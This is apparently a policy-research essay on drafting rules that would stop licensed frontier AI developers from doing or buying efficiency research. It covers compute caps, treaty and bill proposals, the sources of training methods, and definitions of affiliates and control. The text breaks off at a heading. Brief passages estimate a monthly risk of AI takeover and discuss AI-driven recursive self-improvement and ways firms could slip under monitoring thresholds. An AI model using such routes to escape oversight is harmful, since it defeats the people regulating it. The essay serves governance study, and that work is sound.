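# Drafting research rules for licensed AI developers that also cover funded, commissioned, acquired and published work

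## What a research rule tied to licensed developers is

A developer-bound research rule is a legal restriction on AI research that applies to a company because it holds a licence. A government requires a licence from any company that wants to train frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, and bars licence holders from working on efficiency methods, which reach the same AI capability with less computation. A university or start-up without a licence may do the same research. As of December 2026, the United States has no such rule, and neither the bills before Congress nor the best-known proposals for slowing AI appear to contain one. The proposals for slowing AI do contain the two ideas behind it, a limit on computation and a preference for regulating the few companies at the frontier.

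### Why a limit on computation is not enough

A compute cap is a legal limit on the floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a chip) that a developer may spend on training one model. Computation is convenient to regulate, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. But a model's capability also depends on how much the training method gets out of each operation. In symbols:

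effective compute = C × m

where C is the computation used and m is the gain from better methods since some base date. A cap holds C down and does nothing to m.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer training at a cap of 10^24 FLOP could after two years reach a capability that initially required 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the trend lasted ten years, the multiplier would pass 59,000. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also concludes that even a cap below the usual size of training runs would not pause AI, because data quality and algorithms would keep improving.

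Better methods also weaken the inspection that makes a cap enforceable. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) unmonitored, partly because 16 of them need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If methods became nine times more efficient, the same cluster could get the same result in under three months. They also worry about sudden jumps, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and about other approaches to AI that might need far less computation from the start.

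One answer is to keep lowering the cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that starts with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and has the parties review the figure at least once a year, with the expectation that it will have to come down. This does not restrict research, but as methods come to need less compute, the cap has to fall until it covers ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict the research itself, though they grant that doing so is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

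### Restriction by content and restriction by actor

To restrict efficiency research, a legislature can define the research and forbid it to everyone, or forbid it only to a named class of organisations. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 takes the first approach to nuclear secrets. It restricts information about making atomic weapons from the moment the information exists, even if a private company or citizen produced it.

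The case for a content rule is that a method works equally well no matter who finds it. If a developer may not look for a cheaper way to train but a graduate student may, the student can still find it and may well publish it. Small teams also matter more in this field than in most. Scher and colleagues note that work on alternative approaches to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

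But such restrictions harm science and, in the United States, raise an open constitutional question. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether imposing secrecy on privately produced information violates the First Amendment. Machine learning would be harder to keep secret than bomb design because so much of it is already public.

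The case for an actor rule, which binds only licence holders, is mostly about enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, while roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An actor rule covers the smaller group, whose employers have premises that can be inspected and licences that can be revoked. It also keeps the state out of university departments. Nobody seems to have made this case at length for efficiency research in particular, so it has to be drawn from defences of other rules that apply to companies.

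The weakness of a research rule tied to licensed developers is that the research stays lawful outside those companies, and they have a great deal of money to get it done there.

### The fullest content-based text

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They drafted a fifteen-article treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* gives a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run.

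Article VIII deals with research. It covers work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where they would significantly raise capability or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required"
- training spread over many sites, or designed to slip under the compute thresholds
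- advances in making AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body sorts this research into "controlled" work, which each state must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which each state must prevent "by any entity within its jurisdiction". Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications remain unrestricted if they do not advance general capability.

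The word "dramatically" would limit any rule that borrows the first item. A change that saves four per cent of training computation would fall outside it, yet many such changes could add up to a threefold yearly gain. According to the commentary, the prohibition would have to cover *all* research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is much more than the article itself covers. The draft lets the technical body reinterpret the category, so that body could close the gap.

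Paragraph 4 bars the parties from assisting prohibited research by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, among other things. The list is meant to catch projects split across borders, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. These duties fall on states. For private researchers, the ban depends only on what the research is, not on a company's size or status.

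Status matters again for verification. Article IX allows interviews with researchers who used to work on restricted topics, monitoring of where they work, and resident auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI research companies. Even a ban that applies to everyone seems to need a list of the people most worth checking. According to the paper, the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

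### Company-bound pacing

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026, starts from the companies. The authors call their ideas tentative and describe four options for the US government:

1. A temporary pause, for instance by making companies spend all their computation on inference (running existing models) for outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computation, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, with limited exceptions.
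3. A delay on AI-assisted research, so that companies may use a model for AI research and development only if its training ended some nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company. The worked example comes out at roughly a 1% chance of AI takeover per month.

The group would take the simple pause first and later choose between the minimum shares and the delay.

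None of the four forbids a research topic. Under the minimum shares, a company could spend its remaining 5% entirely on efficiency methods, and scarcity would give it good reason to. The authors concede a similar problem with the pause, counting continued human-driven improvements in inference efficiency among the biggest pitfalls. They also list human AI researchers among the things a pacing rule might target, but don't develop a proposal around them.

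Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and over that time an unrestricted m would make any cap ineffective. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down on its own for a year or so before China caught up, and one year of the historical trend loosens a cap by a factor of three. The case for restricting efficiency research is therefore weaker for a short domestic slowdown, unless AI systems themselves begin to speed that research up, the possibility that worries the AI Futures Project most.

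The two proposals also differ on publication. Scher and colleagues would forbid states to publish prohibited research, while the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish what they do with their safety allocation. It reasons that no company will pay for capability research if its competitors get the results free.

Scher and colleagues would ban research no matter who does it. The AI Futures Project would place rules on companies but wouldn't ban any research, so neither text proposes a research ban tied to developers.

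### The law in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws that require disclosure and audits. The main federal bill would take over their role, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Duties rise with the size of the developer, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026) by Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter critical of the bill. Large developers must publish a plan for catastrophic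 risk and pass yearly audits. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years (affiliates included), must also hire independent verification organisations.

The bill licenses verifiers, while developers need no permission to train. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate. The strongest power over developers is an emergency order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes how the Secretary of Commerce could use it to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order applies to a model and would not restrict research on training methods.

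The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to licensing developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it remains in committee. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose to forbid superintelligence to every "person or entity" and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop qualifying models and could lose it for violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Penalties include up to 20 years in prison and extend to anyone who attempts to circumvent the pause.

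How much the pause restricts research depends on what counts as advanced development, which Sanders and Casar do not define in the summary. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. If that is right, a company could probably keep testing efficiency methods on small models during the pause, though this inference rests on a single press report of the threshold.

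Current political proposals come closest to restricting research when they address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Casar said that his bill targets it (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models capable of it. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties on the subject, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only have a federal testing centre track the trend, and it puts no new mandates on companies (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*). On 30 November Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, floated a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful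 new model to develop the next one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). All of these proposals concern research that AI systems carry out or assist, so they would not cover a human team that found the same efficiency method without AI.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted federal oversight of AI, so Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Their survey describes no limit on efficiency research by licence holders. It could have missed a clause in a bill, but Sanders and Casar mention no such limit in their summary either.

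### Discover, obtain, use

Anyone drafting a research rule that binds only licensed developers has no precedent to follow, and the hard part is choosing the verbs that define what a developer may not do. A content rule, which bans the research for everyone, can manage with very few verbs because it leaves a company little to buy or copy, at least within the same jurisdiction. Under an actor rule, which binds only licensed developers, others can lawfully do the research, and a licence holder can get the results in several ways, including buying or copying them.

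Tarnwell's engineers run 400 small experiments and discover a change to the training procedure that cuts the computation needed to reach a given capability by 30%. The plainest wording of a rule, "a licensed developer shall not conduct efficiency research", covers this in-house work and probably nothing else.

A rule against conducting research doesn't cover research that a developer obtains from someone else. Suppose Tarnwell pays an unlicensed ten-person firm to run the same 400 experiments and deliver the code. Tarnwell has conducted no research, so the rule needs verbs such as *fund*, *commission*, *acquire* and *license* to cover the deal. The AI Futures Project had this problem in its own proposal, because a company short of computation could have an outside firm generate training data and send it back. The group's solution was to make companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data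 from outside.

**Use.** A university group with no connection to Tarnwell publishes the method, and Tarnwell's engineers read the paper and build the change into the next large training run. There is no contract or payment, so only a rule about what may go into a training run would cover this case. Scher and colleagues propose a similar check, in which inspectors would confirm that medium-sized runs use only approved methods.

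Published methods rarely work at full scale on the first attempt, so Tarnwell's engineers will probably run their own experiments to adapt this one. A rule that allows use and forbids discovery has to specify whether those experiments are allowed.

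## Where licensed developers' efficiency methods come from

How much each of these verbs matters depends on where large developers have got their efficiency methods so far. If they invented most of them, a ban on conducting efficiency research would cut off most of their supply. If they took most of them from other people's papers, the ban would leave their main source open, and the wording on funding and use would matter more.

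### A catalogue of 36 methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined two models whose developers had described their training in detail: Llama 3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also included the earlier versions they build on, for a total of five models. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 methods that the developers used in pretraining (the main training run, before any fine-tuning) or cited as inspiration. Some change the architecture, while others clean the training data or split one model across thousands of chips.

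For each method, he went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated two quantities. Total computation is the FLOP used to train every model for that paper, including those trained only for comparison. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the researchers' chips in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second); an H100 counts as about 1,000. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

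Nine of the 36 methods took negligible computation, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the answer hasn't changed. Some of them still needed a large cluster. One technique for spreading a model over many chips ran on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under a legal limit on computation. A limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per research group. Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI treaty, puts the first limit at around 10^21 FLOP (Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Eight H100s at full speed could do that much computation in about 35 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably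 detect every cluster of eight H100s.

Under a rule that binds only licensed developers, the early experiments are often cheap to outsource and hard for an inspector to notice.

The estimates may understate or overstate the hardware needed. Only 23 of the 36 methods have a hardware figure, and 13 of those fall below eight H100s. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the follow-up work showing that a method still works in a large model often appeared in other papers, which Barnett didn't count. But researchers under a limit could economise or run their machines for longer.

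Development is also getting more expensive. Among methods that used more than negligible computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold, while performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, the median method would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Of the eight methods the table dates to 2024, seven already took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The "about half" figure covers the whole decade from 2014 to 2024, and recent methods look a good deal less accessible to a small group.

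### Who developed them

Barnett says whether each method originated in industry or academia, but not at which firm. He does say that DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods in its own model, and the scaling experiments in the Llama 3 paper are clearly Meta's. His entries add up as follows.

| Model | Methods | From companies | Of these, the developer's own | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
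| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3 | 24 | 18 | at least 1 | 6 |
| Both, shared methods counted once | 36 | 29 | at least 6 | 7 |

The table has no separate category for independent groups. It also does not show contracts or takeovers, so a method that a developer commissioned, or acquired along with a start-up, would look like any other company's work.

DeepSeek took 12 of its 17 methods from outside. Barnett expects developers to cite their own organisation's work more readily than other people's, so the true outside share may be higher. But he could only study open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would be among the first companies to need a licence, don't describe their training in enough detail, and they may rely more on methods they never publish.

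DeepSeek's own methods generally took more compute than the outside ones. All five took more than 10^21 FLOP and four took more than 8 × 10^22, whereas seven of the 12 outside methods took less than 10^21. The difference is partly due to timing, since all five date from 2024, when everyone's experiments had grown. Six of the seven academic methods took less than 10^21 FLOP, but one of those six ran on hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s, and Barnett doesn't record who supplied it.

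A count also gives a minor tweak the same weight as a major one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts DeepSeek-V3's training at 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on better chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse (*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025)). The paper gives part of the credit to three methods:

- multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model keeps in memory as it reads
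- a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each piece of text through only part of the network
- mixed-precision training, which stores some numbers with fewer digits

DeepSeek invented latent attention and its own variant of mixture-of-experts, so the five in-house methods may have saved much more than five seventeenths of the computation. But some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Barnett leaves estimating the saving from each method to future work.

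Methods from outside a licensed developer may still fall under the rule. Nine of DeepSeek's 12 outside methods came from other companies, and some of those companies, certainly including Google, would hold licences too. If a research rule had bound Google in 2017, it would have covered the team that wrote the Transformer paper. Only the three university methods, and any from companies too small to need a licence, would clearly have remained available. Once all licence holders had stopped doing efficiency research, they could therefore pick up less from others than this history suggests.

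### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method that helps in a small experiment may not help in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Most earlier estimates treat f as fixed, but this paper tests whether it grows with C, the size of the training run.

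They first took a small Transformer and swapped individual components for older versions, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) or the way the model encodes word order. No single component improved efficiency by as much as a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), gave a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Combining the savings claimed in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate the total.

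Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each architecture's results. The models' loss, their error in predicting the next word, fell towards a floor as computation C grew. The distance from that floor shrank in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Because the exponents differ, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or roughly 2.4. In the experiments the advantage was 7.9× at a lenient loss target and 29× at a stricter one.

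At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, extrapolation puts the gain from switching to the Transformer at 352×. A further 3.7× comes from dividing extra computation more evenly between a larger model and more training data, which DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended in 2022, correcting advice from 2020. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360× total gain that the group could reconstruct. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20×.

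The weak point is the extrapolation of the curves over several orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters. When the group varied the gap between the exponents by a quarter, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though the two changes still made up most of it. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, and it didn't test improvements in data.

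The Transformer was better than its predecessor even in tiny models, and its development took 4 × 10^19 FLOP in Barnett's catalogue, so a university could have found it. The Chinchilla result took about 10^23 FLOP, and the old and new recipes perform almost equally near 10^20 FLOP, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A small group would have seen almost no difference between them. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse in small models and better in large ones, in which case a small group would discard them.

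Scher cites practitioners at large companies who report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. Outsiders can therefore propose many methods using little computation, but it may take a large developer to find out which ones are worth using. Since few others can test methods at large scale, such testing is the natural target for a rule on licensed developers, and a broad exemption for adaptation would undermine that rule. Scher notes that it is not publicly established how tightly computation limits frontier research.

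Forethought concludes that where a compute cap holds, restrictions on research are less necessary than the threefold yearly figure suggests. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, it notes that the estimated efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400× to 155× if computation stays at 10^18 FLOP throughout. The smaller gain is a doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of it comes from the Transformer.

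Restrictions on research are less effective when training runs keep growing, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If a licensing system let companies scale up but forbade them to look for better methods, they would have to ignore increasingly obvious improvements.

Forethought is less sure about the later stages of training. It expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale as well but finds no conclusive evidence of this.

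*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different explanation of the MIT result, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up. Under a lasting limit, researchers might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Barnett raises the same possibility for strict caps. If so, a cap would increase the value of the research universities and small firms can do on their own, and a rule that binds only licence holders would miss more of it. The historical record can't settle this, because no developer in it worked under a cap.

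### How fast the gains have come

The threefold yearly efficiency gain behind the MIRI treaty comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), but newer estimates differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) examines benchmark performance, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly other developers match a result with less compute.

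| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining computation needed for a given performance, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same years, rebuilt from small experiments and extrapolated to growing budgets | about 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training computation needed for a given benchmark ability | about 6× (range 1–50×) |
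| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | The same | about 9× (range 3–40×) |
| MIRI | Least computation needed to match an ability already reached, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16–60× |

The 2024 figure may itself be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the way computation and better methods grew together could reduce the estimated total of 22,000× over the period by about a factor of ten.

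The benchmark estimate depends on one uncertain number. Ho and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and then had to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. They used three families of Llama models, each with a single training recipe at several sizes, to estimate k, the ability gained per unit of log computation. With Δb as the yearly gain in ability that computation doesn't explain, the computation needed for a given ability falls each year by a factor of

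exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A small error in k has a large effect. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4×, and the Llama 3.1 family about 20×, a result the group itself finds suspicious. The calculation also assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, which the MIT experiments cast doubt on.

MIRI's figure is higher partly because matching a result is easier than reaching it first. Later developers can train on the outputs of an existing model and already know that the goal is achievable. For each level of ability, MIRI's author tracked the least computation with which any model had reached it. That amount fell by a median of 16× a year across levels. A subjectively weighted average gave about 60×, but the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000×. The author forecasts a rate of 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

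A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The author removed both models and got an average of 44× and the same median as before, 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. Both agreed that 3× is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

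The rate a drafter should use depends on the rule's purpose. A cap meant to keep a known ability out of reach has to withstand the catch-up rate, while progress at the frontier matters more for a rule meant to slow the leading companies. None of these estimates separates gains that developers made in-house from gains they adopted, so a legislator can't use them to work out how much a research ban on licence holders would slow either rate.

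### Company money in university research

Universities supplied seven of Barnett's 36 methods, so it matters how much university research licensed developers already fund. Big Tech companies funded 10% of the papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). The industry-funded share grew from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit institutions are the main funders, and 53% of machine learning papers had no funding.

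If the same tenth applied to the seven academic methods, Big Tech would have funded fewer than one of them. This suggests that grants have brought licensed developers far fewer methods than open publication has, though the sample is far too small to prove it. The conference figures also cover AI research in general and end in 2022. The paper acknowledges that money is not the only form of support. A university group that borrows a company's chips may not be recorded as funded, and for large experiments the chips could matter more than the grant.

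Two of the studies above would be hard cases for a rule on funding. Google DeepMind paid for the benchmark study and employs two of its five authors. The MIT study's main funder was a philanthropic foundation, but Microsoft supported two of the authors. Neither study was meant to invent an efficiency method, but the MIT group trained small models to find out which changes save computation, and an inspector could easily mistake that for the research that a rule binding developers forbids. A ban on "funding efficiency research" would have to say whether measuring the gains counts, regardless of the grant's terms.

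## Deciding which companies count as the licensed developer

A government issues a licence to one company, but the large AI developers are groups with subsidiaries, foreign offices, joint ventures and outside investors. A research rule for licensed developers therefore needs a size test to determine who must hold a licence and a perimeter to determine which related companies the rule binds. American legislators have written several size tests for AI. The most useful wording for the perimeter comes from sanctions and export controls.

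### The case for regulating companies

AI safety laws usually apply to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that whether the rules apply should depend on a characteristic of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. They were considering duties like disclosure and risk management, and don't discuss a ban on research.

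One objection to FLOP triggers is that the operations are hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, and a statute would have to specify whether that computation counts. Training FLOP is also becoming a poorer guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a California bill from that year.

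FLOP triggers create another problem for a research rule, because a developer can leave the licensing system by improving its methods. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain assumed in MIRI's treaty, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP this year needs only 10^26 next year. A developer content to repeat its current results could then train without a licence, with no limit on its efficiency research. The leading companies would probably keep scaling up, but a company just above the threshold might not.

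Companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms developing frontier AI, and think legislators without technical training can follow a firm's budget more easily than its training methods. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions, rather than approving one product at a time as they do with drugs, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

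Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider regulating dangerous "algorithmic secrets" directly. They doubt that a legislature could describe such algorithms in advance, and warn that the description might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. They are worried about theft, but anyone drafting a list of forbidden efficiency methods would have the same difficulty.

The obvious way around a company-based rule is to split one developer into several, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has tools for this:

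- veil piercing, by which courts hold owners liable for a company that is a mere shell
- substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies
- the integrated enterprise test, under which labour law treats nominally separate firms as one employer
- common control tests in banking regulation

They add that bad-faith restructuring would be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier. That seems right for a developer that splits its own budget among new subsidiaries. But courts apply most of these doctrines after the fact, and an independent start-up would not normally count under any of them as part of a developer that holds a large minority stake in it.

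They are more worried that a rule for the biggest companies covers too little. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating a few firms may not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They still think the leading firms would need their own rules. For efficiency research, a rule limited to the biggest companies would cover too little from the start, since about half the methods in Barnett's catalogue were within reach of a group with eight H100s.

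### Revenue and research spending

Anthropic published a framework for federal rules in June 2026 and has since turned it into a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contains another size test.

| Law or proposal | Model test | Money test |
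|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year, affiliates included |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large models" | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
| ARI | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million on training in the past year |

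Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A spending test would include that laboratory, but drafters would then have to define what counts as research spending.

Suppose Tarnwell trains very large models and earns $300 million a year from AI, so whether it meets Anthropic's financial test depends only on its research spending. It spends $900 million on its own staff and experiments and pays outside firms another $200 million for research. Tarnwell is below the threshold if only in-house work counts, but above it, at $1.1 billion, if outsourced work counts too. Baker Botts' summary doesn't mention outsourced work. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text applies to an entity that "has spent" the money on covered research, which probably includes payments to contractors, although they don't say so. American accounting standards would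 include the $200 million in Tarnwell's own research costs, because they count research that others carry out on a company's behalf.

If outsourced work didn't count toward the licensing threshold, a developer could exempt far more research than it outsourced. A developer that spends $1.1 billion in-house could move $100 million of that to contractors, leaving exactly $1 billion. Because only developers that spend more than $1 billion need a licence, it would no longer need one, and the research rule would no longer apply to the $1 billion of work it kept in-house.

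If the contractor is a sister company, the regulator has to avoid counting the money twice. Tarnwell records a $200 million payment and the sister company records $200 million of research, so adding their books together gives $1.3 billion for $1.1 billion of work. The total should leave out payments within the group.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger depends on last year's spending and this year's planned spending, so a developer that cuts its budget below the threshold stays covered for that year and drops out the next, provided it keeps its spending low. Under a research rule with this trigger, a developer could spend below the threshold for two years and do its efficiency research in the second. Requiring a minimum period below the threshold, such as three years, before coverage ends would make that much less attractive.

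Even a perfect size test determines only whether Tarnwell needs a licence. Stopping the contractors from doing the research is a matter for the rules on commissioned work.

### What "together with its affiliates" does

California and Illinois define an affiliate in the same words, as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" a given company, "directly or indirectly". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives the Californian text. The Illinois wording is from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

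Both states use the definition to add up revenue. A frontier developer becomes a "large" one if it earned more than $500 million in a year "together with its affiliates". Only the developer itself, not its sister companies, has to publish safety plans and report incidents. This does little harm in a disclosure law, since the company that trains the model has the information. Under a research rule that copied the phrase, the whole group's revenue would count towards whether Tarnwell needs a licence, but its sister companies would be free to do the forbidden research.

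Neither California nor Illinois defines *control*. Illinois defines a *person* to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that train a model together can count as one developer. California has no such definition in its AI chapter.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The omission looks like a mistake, and the states' wording, "directly or indirectly", avoids it. A House discussion draft also applies its threshold to a developer "collectively with its affiliates", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

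Senator Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of large AI data centres, treats neighbouring buildings as one site if their owners are under common control. A developer therefore could not keep a project under the 20-megawatt line by giving half of it to a sister company. A research rule likewise needs to prevent developers from avoiding it by moving research teams to a sister company.

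Banking law shows how to define control. Under the US Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control below 25% if the company exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management. The fixed threshold gives companies certainty, and the Federal Reserve's discretion makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by holding 24% while still running the bank.

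### The submarine office in The Hague

If a rule binds only the licence holder, the holder can do the restricted work through another company it owns. German shipyards did this after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles forbade "the construction or acquisition of any submarine" in Germany, so in 1922 three German yards set up a design office in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. Its engineers designed submarines for foreign navies, including those of Turkey, Finland and Spain, and yards outside Germany built them. The German navy secretly supported the work.

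This kept German designers in practice and produced boats they could test. When Germany openly resumed building submarines in 1935, its small Type II boats followed a design the office had already tested in Finland.

The treaty's ban did not cover design and applied only within Germany. Covering design would not have been enough, because the office was a Dutch company and the obligation fell on Germany. A modern legislature has the same problem if a licensed developer opens a laboratory abroad. It may have little power over the laboratory, but it does have power over the licence holder.

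Under American sanctions on Iran, an American firm is liable for civil penalties if a foreign company it owns or controls does forbidden business with Iran. Ownership means holding at least half the equity, by votes or by value. Control means holding a majority of board seats or having any other power over the company's actions, policies or personnel. A research rule could use the same definitions and make a licensed developer liable for civil penalties when a company it owns or controls breaks the rule.

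The Dutch office also had three parent companies. If no yard held a majority, a test based on control by a single company could fail to cover the office. The law would have to either count the three holdings together or treat owners who act together as one person, as Illinois does.

### The 50 per cent test

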